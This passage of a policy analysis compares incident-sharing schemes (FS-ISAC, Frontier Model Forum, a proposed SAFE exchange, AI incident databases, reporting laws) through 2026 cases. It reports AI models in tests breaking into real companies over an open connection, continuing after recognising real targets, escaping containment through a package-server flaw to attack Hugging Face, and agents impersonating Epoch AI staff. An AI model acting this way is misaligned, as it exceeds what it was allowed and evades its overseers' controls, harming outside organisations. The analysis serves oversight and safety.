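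The warning came much faster in 2026. Irregular told OpenAI about the problem two days after hearing of it from Anthropic, while Babcock & Wilcox took nine months to answer one letter. But Irregular's case was easier to make because its customers' models had already broken into real systems. The Davis-Besse and United warnings both came from near misses, and people who report a near miss have to persuade others that it could have been worse. OpenAI's staff faced that problem in June, when agents were misusing a package server but had not yet attacked Hugging Face.

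Competition makes the nuclear example less encouraging. In 1979 most US electricity companies had a regional monopoly, so they could admit a mistake to one another without losing customers. AI laboratories compete for the same customers and have no equivalent of Price-Anderson to make them pay for one another's accidents. Rivals can still learn from one another, since airlines compete too and the launch data cover decades of competition between the United States and the Soviet Union. But airliner crashes and failed launches are hard to hide. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into did not notice, so a rival laboratory had little chance of noticing either.

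AI also lacks a settled design. Reactors of one type run for decades, so a lesson about a relief valve stays useful for as long as the valve is in use. Haunschild and Sullivan fit their airline data best when they counted only the last three years of an airline's accidents and gave the most recent the most weight. Three years covers several generations of AI models. Some lessons will outlast those generations, such as testing the outgoing connection before every run. But a finding that a model stops when it recognises a real target may not hold for its successor. AISI's accident began with a judgment about internet access that AISI had made for weaker models.

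Nobody could yet repeat the airline study with AI laboratories. Airlines have to report accidents, and the number of departures is public, so researchers can calculate an accident rate. Laboratories rarely publish how many tests they run, and they have disclosed few incidents. Until there are comparable figures, researchers can use the older industries to decide where to look for learning, but not to predict how often it will succeed.

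The differences among firms may carry over better to AI laboratories. The largest laboratories have staff who can read a rival's incident report and search their own records, much as the generalist airlines could. A smaller developer may have nobody to do this and would depend more on others to turn the report into a specific instruction. In the summer of 2026, the laboratories and their contractor did most of that work themselves.

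## Security information-sharing bodies and the Frontier Model Forum

The Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) is a permanent organisation that collects warnings from individual banks, insurers, payment companies and similar businesses, adds advice and passes them on to the rest. According to FS-ISAC, its members hold $100 trillion in assets in more than 75 countries. AI companies have a much younger and smaller arrangement, which six of them run through the Frontier Model Forum.

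### How an ISAC handles a warning

Under FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules*, regulated financial firms and their trade associations can become full members. Security vendors join on narrower terms, and small US banks and credit unions can choose to receive only critical alerts. A regulator's staff can see the information only if they are authorised and need it to protect the regulator's own systems. A bank can therefore tell its peers about an attack without telling its supervisor at the same time.

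A typical warning goes through these steps:

1. A member reports an attack, a suspected flaw or a lesson from an earlier incident. Reporting is voluntary.
2. Software confirms who sent the report and extracts technical traces of the attack, such as the internet addresses the attacker used.
3. Analysts assess the report and check the traces against earlier reports and commercial data.
4. FS-ISAC writes an alert, leaving out the sender's name unless the sender has agreed to its use. FS-ISAC lists the contents of an alert as a description of the threat, its severity and recommended solutions.
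5. FS-ISAC sends the alert to groups of members, which it can divide by region, type of business or level of membership.

Each piece of information also has a coloured label that limits who may see it. FS-ISAC uses four.

| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the audience that the source has specified |
| Amber | A member's own staff who need it, and service providers with a contractual duty of confidentiality |
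| Green | Other members, trusted government and infrastructure partners, and contracted service providers |
| White | Anyone |

Anything without a label counts as amber. Firms that leave FS-ISAC still have to respect the red and amber labels, and FS-ISAC shares nothing with government partners without the originator's permission. The labels do not override a court order.

An amber label would suit many faults in AI testing. A laboratory could pass a rival's warning to its own testing contractor if the contractor had agreed to keep it confidential, but could not forward it to a developer outside the group. The laboratory would also need a separate way to notify any company its model had attacked.

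FS-ISAC gives widely used suppliers a single channel for reaching the whole financial sector during an incident. Suppliers cannot use its alert and chat platforms, so they can warn the banks but not read the banks' reports. In July 2026, Irregular had no comparable channel for reaching laboratories that were not its customers.

### Members who only listen

FS-ISAC had more than 7,000 member institutions in 2016, its chief told CU Times (2016). Nearly half of them, more than 3,200, had joined since January 2014, largely because US financial regulators had recommended joining. Regulators' recommendations strongly influence banks, but AI laboratories have no regulator with comparable power over them.

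A small bank can join an ISAC, read every alert and never report anything, which is the free-riding that economic models predict. Few companies in the 2002 survey had told an ISAC about an incident, which fits the prediction. But FS-ISAC has grown so much since then that the survey is a poor guide to its members today.

FS-ISAC rewards members who share information. It considers how much each candidate has shared when it fills the regional committees that set its official threat level. It counts public information from the internet as a member's submission only if the member can connect it to something that happened at its own firm, which makes it harder for members to look active by forwarding news.

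Free-riding does less damage in a large group. If only 5 per cent of 7,000 members reported anything, FS-ISAC would still hear from 350 firms. In a group of six AI companies, if one member stays silent, the group loses a sixth of its possible sources, and perhaps the only one that has seen a particular fault. However, the other five are more likely to notice the silence than members of a large group would be.

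Membership totals are also weak evidence that alerts arrive in time or help recipients. To judge whether its products succeed, FS-ISAC monitors how members use its platforms, but a bank can open an alert and change nothing. Better measures would be the time from the first detection of a problem to the alert, and the share of recipients that found and fixed the same problem.

### Legal protection that keeps expiring

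The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives US companies some legal protection when they exchange threat information with the government or one another. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains that the Act shields them from liability, including under antitrust law. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* adds that the Act exempts the information from freedom-of-information requests and lets companies share it without waiving legal privilege. These provisions reduce several of the risks of being the first to disclose a problem, but they don't prevent embarrassment or stop a competitor from learning what an unreleased model can do.

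Congress gave the Act a ten-year life and has since extended it for only a few months at a time.

| Date | Status of the 2015 Act |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The original term ends and the Act lapses |
| Late 2025 | Congress extends it to 30 January 2026 |
| 30 January 2026 | The Act lapses again |
| 3 February 2026 | A new law extends it to 30 September 2026 |
| September 2026 | A stopgap funding bill moves the expiry date to 11 December |

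The Act was still in force in late November 2026, with 18 days left, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House version of the annual defence bill would renew it for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a long renewal. He wants it to include a ban on government pressure on social media companies over what their users post, which has little to do with threat data.

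Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* notes that the February law applied retroactively to the first lapse. That helps a company that shared information in October 2025, but its lawyers could not have known then that Congress would backdate the protection.

It is less clear how much the uncertainty has reduced sharing. In November 2026, 35 business groups told Congress that the speed of sharing depends on the legal certainty the Act provides. But Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call he had not seen "too much change". This admission is fairly credible because Daniel also wants the Act renewed. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. AI laboratories are more like these newcomers than like banks that have exchanged alerts for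 years.

The Act protects the sharing of threat indicators and defensive measures. A laboratory could plausibly describe an open network connection as a weakness that attackers might use. A misunderstanding with a contractor, or the finding that a model kept attacking after recognising a real target, would be harder to fit into either category. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires but would like Congress to update them. His example is distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

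### The AI-ISAC that has not opened

The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the Department of Homeland Security create and run an AI-ISAC to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure, such as energy and banking. Cybersecurity Dive observed that it would be the first ISAC without a sector of its own. IT-ISAC, the technology industry's existing centre, objected in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that ISACs could already do this work. IT-ISAC has a stake in the matter because the new body would compete with it, but a new body does need time to gain its members' trust.

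In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, described the project as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Nobody appears to have announced a launch since.

The White House also set up a group in July 2026 for AI developers and providers of essential services to share software flaws found by AI systems and avoid duplicating work, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). In October President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) notes that CISA had no visible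 part in it. By 12 November members of an AI task force were discussing how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

These efforts mainly concern attacks on other organisations' systems, or flaws in those systems. An older scheme would better suit a laboratory whose own test has gone wrong. CISA (2025), a playbook published in January 2025, explains how to voluntarily share incidents and vulnerabilities associated with AI systems, and what the agency does with the information. The playbook's value depends on whether CISA has the staff to act on a report. Daniel told Roll Call that CISA had been issuing fewer alerts, which he blamed on cuts to staff and funding.

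### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

The Frontier Model Forum's member companies signed their information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum lists the participants as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All four laboratories that Irregular's error affected therefore already had a confidential way to share information with one another.

Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* limits the exchange to three categories:

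- **Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws** that may compromise a frontier model's safety, security or intended functions. Examples include jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safeguards, and data poisoning, which corrupts the material a model learns from.
- **Threats**, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it.
- **Capabilities of concern**, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

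The agreement also limits how recipients may use the information. They can use it to look for security gaps in their own systems, improve safety evaluations or prepare for incidents, but not to make a more competitive product. The Forum argues that the narrow scope brings together the specialists who work on each problem and spares them many irrelevant reports.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had used some of this material to write guidance and build test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, requests about biology or hacking that could have a legitimate or harmful purpose. The update did not give the number of reports, name the companies that made them or describe any specific repair. In May, the Forum called the first year's results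 promising and credited the exchange with concrete improvements at member firms, again without naming one.

The Forum plans to test sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, and to explore channels with governments. In May it was still working on this. Developers such as xAI, Mistral and Moonshot are outside the agreement, as are Irregular and the other testing contractors.

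### Whether a contractor's wrong setting qualifies

The three categories concern models, but Irregular's mistake was in the machines around them. The table compares parts of the 2026 incidents with the Forum's definitions.

| Possible warning | Vulnerability or weakness | Threat | Capability of concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular's test machines can reach the internet | On a broad reading | No | No |
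| The prompt wrongly says there is no internet | On a broad reading | No | No |
| A model continues after recognising a real target | Arguably | No | Yes |
| A package proxy has an unknown flaw | On a broad reading | No | No |
| A model finds and uses that flaw to escape | Arguably | No | Yes |

On a broad reading, an unnoticed internet connection could reasonably count as a weakness that compromises a frontier model's safety, because the model is less safe than its developer thinks. But all the Forum's examples in this category are attacks on a model or its safeguards, so an employee could easily decide that a contractor's network error doesn't belong there. The "threats" category covers attacks on models, so it doesn't cover the 2026 attacks, which were carried out by models.

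Among the Forum's categories, "capabilities of concern" most clearly fits a testing failure of this kind, but it covers only part of what a rival needs to know. If Anthropic reported only that Claude had broken into a real company during a test, Google would learn something about frontier models but nothing about the open connection in its own tests. The rules on how recipients may use shared information are broader than the categories, because they let a recipient search its own systems for security gaps. The Forum could solve most of the problem by adding test environments and their suppliers to its list of examples.

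### The Forum during the 2026 incidents

The Forum has not publicly described playing any part in the response to the 2026 incidents. Its *Publications* contained nothing about them as of 10 September. The documents it issued in July covered multilingual evaluations and AI tools for biology. The companies say the news spread through public posts and direct messages, and that Irregular told its customers.

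The Forum's exchanges are confidential, so it may still have helped in private. But when Anthropic searched its records, it had the wrong benchmark in mind for OpenAI's incident. A detailed message between the two companies would probably have corrected that, so the mistake is weak evidence that the Forum did not help.

The Forum could not have saved much time once Anthropic had found the fault, because Irregular notified its customers within days. It could have been more useful earlier, because the other five members would have had several weeks to look for similar behaviour if OpenAI had told them about the warning signs of May and June. But OpenAI's own incident leaders had not understood the significance of the agents' message board, so they did not know they had a warning to share.

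### Flaws with a maker, and mistakes without one

Software security has a well-established process for reporting flaws and warning the people they affect. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and gives it time to prepare a patch. The flaw gets a number in a public catalogue so that everyone can refer to it unambiguously. The maker then releases the patch with an advisory, and customers can check whether their version needs it.

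OpenAI followed the first part of this route with Artifactory, reporting the flaw its models had used and others they identified during its review. In July it said it was working with the maker on a patch and had meanwhile put strict controls on its systems, even though these slowed its research. The statement did not include a catalogue number for the flaw or a date for the patch.

This route has weaknesses too. Many operators do not install patches, as Heartbleed showed. Daniel also said that the US standards institute NIST now adds explanatory detail to only some of the vulnerabilities in its catalogue, which makes it harder for customers to judge which ones matter.

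The route for reporting flaws suits AI models less well than ordinary software. The same jailbreak may work on several companies' models, but the person who finds it often tells only one developer, or nobody. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) proposes a standard report form and a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass each report to every affected developer.

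A wrong setting is harder still. In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that when a model uses access it should not have had, "there's no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish". A customer has no version number to look up, so it has to know how its own tests should work and check whether they do.

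Irregular's error was an easier case than most because one company had made it and could correct it for every customer, as a software maker would. But another contractor could have made the same mistake independently, and no software maker is responsible for telling that contractor. In August, Irregular itself described internet access as a problem related to "many different incidents by multiple organizations", according to The Record.

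A later accident occurred at a different evaluator, Trajectory Labs. In October 2026, during an outside test of models' alignment, AI agents probed the website of the research organisation Epoch AI and impersonated its staff, as Epoch AI reported in *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. The agents reached no private data. Accounts of models straying from their tests had been public for more than two months by then, but that was not enough to prevent another case, although the cause may have been quite different from the one at Irregular.

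### A proposed exchange for AI failures

One proposal would create a separate channel for reporting wrong settings and misunderstandings. On 4 August 2026, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 100 organisations that Nvidia brought together, published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation as a model. SAFE would collect reports of incidents and near misses, notify the organisations affected, and publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings for others to reuse.

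Unlike the Forum's categories, SAFE's draft explicitly covers the environments that models run in, the people who operate them and suppliers. Irregular's open connection would clearly qualify. OpenAI's experience in June would also qualify, because the draft includes near misses. Krell expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because an agent that tests a boundary and fails rarely makes the news.

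According to Cybersecurity Dive, the draft would also give members four business days to report an incident to the exchange and 30 days to publish a preliminary report, subject to legal, security and investigative limits. The first deadline would have changed little in the Irregular case, because Anthropic had identified its incidents by Friday 24 July and published on 30 July, four business days later. The second deadline would have mattered more for Google. If the 30 days had started on 29 July, a preliminary report would have been due on 28 August, three weeks before Google confirmed its incidents.

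These deadlines would bind only members, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not belong to the alliance. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models attacked, helped write the draft. SAFE could therefore begin with good information from victims and security companies but very little from the two laboratories that have disclosed the most. Techzine reports that the alliance moved to the Linux Foundation in September so that Nvidia would no longer steer it. Nvidia's customers and competitors may now find it easier to join, but they would still have to accept the deadlines.

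### Cartels, secrecy and missing figures

Six companies that dominate an industry and meet in private could agree on matters other than safety, such as delaying a release, or which contractors to hire and how much to pay them. The Forum says its legal arrangements ensure compliance with antitrust law, but outsiders can't check this because the details are not public. FS-ISAC's published rules are more specific. Members may not organise a boycott or discuss prices, sales terms or business plans, even those of their suppliers, and each firm must decide for itself what to buy. The board can expel a firm that breaks these rules.

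Such rules would still allow a laboratory to tell rivals that a contractor's test machines were online, but the laboratories could not jointly agree to drop the contractor. It is less clear whether they could discuss who should check the network settings, because each laboratory's contract may specify this. A cautious lawyer might stop that discussion, although a misunderstanding about who should check the settings may have contributed to the 2026 incidents. The laboratories could avoid the problem by exchanging a technical checklist without discussing the terms on which anyone had agreed to use it.

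A harder objection is that the sharing is secret, although the organisations that models attacked and developers outside the group also have an interest in what the laboratories tell one another. The usual reply is that companies would say much less in public, and FS-ISAC keeps regulators out for a similar reason. But a sharing body can still publish the lessons while keeping its sources confidential. NASA publishes what it learns from pilots without naming them, and SAFE would do something similar.

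Removing names from reports hides the sender less well when there are so few companies. An unattributed report in FS-ISAC could come from any of thousands of institutions. In the Forum, a member knows that such a report came from one of five others, and a detail about the model or the benchmark may identify which one. An AI exchange may need to depend more on rules about how recipients use a report than on hiding who sent it. The Forum's agreement has such rules, but the Forum has not published any penalty for breaking them.

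The lack of figures is the easiest of these problems to fix. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether the exchange is active or dormant. The Forum could reasonably answer that its work is new, and that publishing a count of reports might encourage members to send trivial ones. It could avoid trivial reports by counting only the warnings each year that led at least one recipient to find a fault in its own systems. It could also publish the typical time between discovering a fault and notifying other members. Neither figure would identify a company or a model.

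## AI incident databases and legally required reports

Anyone can search the public databases of AI incidents, whereas outsiders cannot see what members of the Frontier Model Forum tell one another. Officials and researchers mainly use the databases to track harm from AI. A laboratory could also use them to learn whether a rival's accident might happen in its own tests, if the entries are detailed enough.

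### Who collects incidents and what they include

The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database (AIID). Anyone can submit a news story or other public report of an alleged harm or near miss involving an AI system. Editors review each submission and either add it to an existing incident or create a new numbered incident. Google's case, which became public in September 2026, is incident 1700.

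In *AI Incident Roundup*, AIID editor Atherton (2026) sorted the 148 incidents added to the database from May to July 2026 by theme. Scams and impersonation made up the largest group, with 27, followed by political influence operations, with 25. Only 11 concerned AI agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Atherton warned against treating these figures as a measure of how often each harm occurs, because they partly reflect what the editors chose to research. For example, after noticing reports of faked election videos in Kosovo, Atherton searched the local press for earlier cases. Judging by the titles, 15 of the 148 incidents concern Kosovo, a country with fewer than two million people.

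The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses software to gather news stories. AI summarizes each event, explains why it counts as an incident or a hazard, and labels the industry, the type of harm, the people affected and the AI system's task. In mid-September 2026 the monitor had about 17,629 entries, roughly ten times as many as AIID.

Much of the difference comes from hazards, which need only be plausible future harms. Eight of the 17 entries at the top of the list in mid-September were hazards, including entries on a speech by China's minister of state security and a television interview with Anthropic's chief executive. Two of the eight covered the same call by AI company leaders to slow development.

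AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is an independent collection that covers disputes about a system's use as well as incidents. It also includes automated systems that would not usually count as AI. Like AIID, it depends heavily on what journalists and volunteers notice.

According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify 1,600 incidents from AIID's reports by risk, cause and severity. The tracker collects no incidents of its own, so it has the same gaps as AIID, and MIT warns that voluntary reporting makes some sampling bias inevitable. Only 2 per cent of the incidents occurred before a system's deployment, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*. Testing accidents may be more common than this figure suggests, because the public seldom hears about a failed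 test unless the developer discloses it.

The OECD has also published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria for describing an incident. It would make reports from different countries easier to compare, but it does not require anyone to file a report.

### How often two readers agree

A laboratory that wants only the serious cases has to trust the severity ratings. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test of their reliability. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports on ten incidents and classified each incident independently. They then resolved their disagreements, and MIT compared the classifications of eight language models with the agreed answers.

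MIT measured how closely the two reviewers agreed on severity, using a score that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The score penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Agreement on severity was 0.31, which researchers conventionally call "fair". Agreement on the level of risk under the EU AI Act was 0.56, or "moderate". The ratings required judgment, and some of the reports were incomplete.

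Several of the eight models matched the reviewers' level of agreement on severity, but four did worse than chance on the EU risk levels. After MIT rewrote the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or beat the reviewers' level on all five classifications. But MIT developed the new instructions on the same ten incidents, so the improvement may not carry over to others. MIT plans a larger study with some incidents held back for checking.

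A model that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other is useful for sorting thousands of reports. But when two trained readers agree only fairly well on severity, a laboratory that reads only the incidents rated above some cut-off will miss cases that another reader would have rated above it.

### One contractor's mistake in two databases

The Irregular fault is a good test of these databases because one open connection led to incidents at four companies, which have publicly described the cause.

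The AI Incident Database split the fault into several incidents. Its *Irregular* page links the contractor to six: four for Anthropic, one for Meta, and one for Google that covers all three companies Gemini entered. The page usefully shows that three laboratories had trouble with the same contractor, but it does not list a fourth laboratory's incident there, OpenAI's.

The links between the entries are weaker. The AI Incident Database (AIID) can group similar cases as "variants", but only if they share the same causes, harms and AI system, and these incidents involved different models. AIID's *Incident 1629* (2026) covers the research model that scanned about 9,000 targets, and an editor's note there links Anthropic's first three incidents. In AIID's *Incident 1649* (2026), on Meta, the editors cite Anthropic's January run as a similar case. Software also suggests related entries by comparing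 their texts. For Meta's break-in, it suggested an incident in which a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear spray.

The OECD's monitor divides the same fault differently, into at least six entries. The first, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), covers all three incidents that Anthropic had announced. A later one, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), covers the same three.

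Meta's model broke into another company's systems once during testing, and that incident has three entries of its own. OECD's *Meta Fined for AI-Driven Harm to Children and AI Model Security Breach* (2026) combines it with an unrelated $567 million court ruling in New Mexico. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) reports that no damage occurred, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) reports that the model modified the other company's systems. Only OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta together.

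| Entry | Names Irregular | Cause in the summary | Repair in the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID 1627 to 1629, Anthropic | Yes | A matching domain name in one, none in the others | None |
| AIID 1649, Meta | Yes | Misconfigured test environment | None |
| OECD, 30 July, Anthropic | No | Misconfiguration | None |
| OECD, 5 August, Meta and court ruling | No | None | None |
| OECD, 6 August, Meta, no damage | No | A "misconfigured AI model" | None |
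| OECD, 6 August, Meta, systems modified | Yes | Misconfiguration by Irregular | None |
| OECD, 10 August, three developers | Yes | Misconfigured test environment | None |
| OECD, 1 September, Anthropic | No | Misconfigured test environments | A training pause and general security changes |

No summary explains how anyone closed the connection. One wrongly attributes the mistake to Meta's model, when it was in the test machines. The OECD's labels for Anthropic's incidents also vary. The July entry lists the type of harm as human rights and reputation, while the September entry lists property and reputation. The September entry also gives the models' task as detecting anomalies, although they were breaking into computers.

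AIID's summaries are more accurate, and its editors attach the original sources. Each of Anthropic's first three incidents has 16 reports, including Anthropic's own account, so a patient reader can find the cause and much of how it was fixed. This works less well when a developer has published little, as with Google's entry, which has one report.

Database entries can omit details that other laboratories need, even when a failure involves a known product. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) notes that both companies strengthened their safeguards, but its summary does not mention Artifactory, the product that other laboratories would need to check.

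### What another laboratory would need to know

The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), has a separate record for each flaw, which names the vendor, the product and the affected versions. If attackers use one flaw to break into a hundred companies, all hundred cases share a CVE number. A security team can compare the record with its own list of software without reading about any of the attacks.

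AI incident databases start from the harm. That suits a researcher who wants to know whom AI has hurt, but a laboratory looking for its own faults needs a record of the shared cause, with the separate incidents attached to it. For the Irregular fault, such a record could look like this:

| Field | Entry for the Irregular fault | What a laboratory could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Affected component | Machines for hacking tests that Irregular built | Ask whether it has used them |
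| Expected and actual setting | Prompts ruled out internet access, but the machines had it | Compare its own prompts with its network settings |
| Period | January to July 2026, from the known incidents | Decide which old transcripts to search |
| Way to check | Try to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox | Run the same check |
| Repair | Irregular disabled the affected test and corrected the setting in late July | Ask whether the repair covers its own tests |
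| Confirmation | No outside check announced | Arrange one |
| Related incidents | Every known break-in through the connection | See what different models did |

The "way to check" field would help most, because even a laboratory that has never hired Irregular could use it. The "affected component" field would be harder to complete. A CVE record can identify a product by its version number, but Irregular has not published names or versions for the scenarios involved.

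AIID's editors did not know when the research model's run took place, so they dated the incident 30 July, the day Anthropic disclosed it, and explained this in a note. AIID also publishes a chart of how long incidents take to reach the press, according to the AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries*. The chart measures the gap between the incident date and the first report. For this incident the gap would be zero, although Anthropic found the run only by searching old transcripts. Recording separate dates for the event, its discovery and its disclosure would avoid this problem.

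Developers may hesitate to publish so much. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes one list of details for incident reports and another of records that companies should keep and give to investigators on request. Under a similar division, a public entry could contain the fields above while the developer kept the full transcript.

### What the law requires developers to report

A developer can ignore a voluntary database, but several governments now require reports of certain incidents.

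| Law | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the urgent cases |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours in similar emergencies | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
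| The EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay", with deadlines of 2 to 15 days in the code of practice | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It resembles the California and New York laws but also requires independent audits of large developers.

The state laws require little detail. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), a report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. California requires much the same. Neither state requires the developer to name the supplier, the cause or the repair, although a developer could mention them in the description.

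Members of the public can also file reports in California, according to Sidley, and in New York, according to IRMI. Hugging Face could therefore have reported the intrusion into its systems if it had known whose models were responsible. A federal rule may eventually replace part of New York's arrangement, because the state's new office can approve federal laws or guidance as alternative standards for incident reporting, according to Davis Polk.

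### Whether a failed test counts

The state laws cover what developers do with a model internally, so a failure does not escape them merely because the model is unreleased. The harder condition is harm. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and the RAISE Act's definition is nearly the same:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
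- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that the two states define catastrophic risk the same way.

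None of the known break-ins through Irregular's connection comes close to meeting any of the first three conditions. Models took credentials, copied data and altered a database, but nobody has reported an injury or damage on that scale. The fourth condition requires no harm, but the models apparently did not try to deceive their own developers when they attacked outside companies. Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google therefore probably had no duty to report these incidents to California.

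OpenAI's Hugging Face incident is harder to classify. Its models got around the company's controls and passed messages through a package server. OpenAI had not designed the test to see whether they would escape, so the exception for deliberate tests might not apply. But exploiting a flaw in a server is not obviously deception. OpenAI would also have to judge whether the behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

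California chose its threshold deliberately. An analysis by the California State Assembly records that amendments limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that result in harm. This keeps the number of reports manageable, but it excludes most of the near misses that other laboratories could learn from without anyone being harmed. If Illinois uses a similar threshold, its law will exclude the same test failures.

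The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident is wider in some respects, as it includes serious harm to property and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Claude Opus 4.7's download of user data from a real company may have been such a breach if the data belonged to people in Europe, but Anthropic has not identified the company. The code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

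EU law is less clear than California's about whether developers must report incidents that occur before a model is released. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but the code asks developers to manage the most serious risks throughout a model's life. A break-in by a model already on sale in Europe is therefore more likely to be reportable than the same act by an unreleased research model, even though the harm to the victim is the same.

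The code's reports would be more useful to other laboratories because signatories agree to describe the chain of events, the root cause and their response, and to update the first report as they learn more. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025, but Meta declined. Meta must still report serious incidents under the Act, but it has not agreed to the code's list of what a report should contain.

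### Whether the lessons come back

Legally required incident reports go to the government. In California, the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may share them with the legislature, the governor, federal authorities or other state agencies, but not with other developers (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The law also exempts the reports from public records requests and requires agencies to consider trade secrets and security before sharing them.

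From 2027, California's emergency office must publish an annual summary of anonymous, combined information. New York's office begins annual reports in 2028. These summaries may help legislators see whether a problem is growing, but they will arrive too late to help a laboratory with an open connection. If a developer reported a fault in February and the state described it the following January, the other laboratories would have run 11 more months of tests. With so few reports, officials may also have to leave out the name of the contractor or benchmark, which the other laboratories need, to keep the developer anonymous.

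The EU's AI Office is better placed to warn other developers, because it could receive one developer's description of what caused an incident while supervising that developer's competitors. But neither the Act nor the code requires it to share the lesson with them.

Shorter deadlines would not have helped much in July 2026. Anthropic had identified three incidents by 24 July, so New York's 72 hours would have ended on 27 July, the day Anthropic notified Irregular. California's 15 days would have ended on 8 August, more than a week after Anthropic published its findings. Both deadlines run from when the developer learns of an incident, so neither law would have shortened the months that passed before anyone searched the records. The public also would not have learned anything from a confidential report by Google before September, because Google had decided that its incidents did not require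 disclosure.

The Frontier Model Forum adds that an agency can receive reports without being able to act on them. California assigned the job of receiving them to an office that mainly handles emergencies such as fires and earthquakes. To turn a developer's short description into a warning, the office would need staff who understand how laboratories test models, and the authority to contact the developer's suppliers.

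### Public names or confidential reports

Public reports that name the companies involved in an incident reach people whom no regulator would think to contact. A small developer can search the AI Incident Database (AIID) for its testing contractor, and a company that finds strange activity in its logs can compare the dates with those of reported incidents. Confidential reports help them only if the agency that receives the reports passes the information on.

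Confidentiality does encourage companies to report earlier and in more detail, because they may not yet know the cause and a public mistake could expose them to a lawsuit or unfairly damage a supplier. The Forum warns that reports will be premature and unreliable if deadlines assume that the analysis is finished. Anthropic's case supports this, since its first explanation of why Claude had continued its attacks turned out to be too confident. The EU code addresses the problem by asking for an early report and later corrections.

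Aviation's confidential reporting system has shown that an agency can publish a lesson while protecting the person who supplied it. AI incident reports, however, need to name shared contractors, because a warning about a contractor is of little use without the name. The victims' names matter less. AIID does not identify the three companies whose systems Gemini entered, for example, and a laboratory can still learn from the entry.

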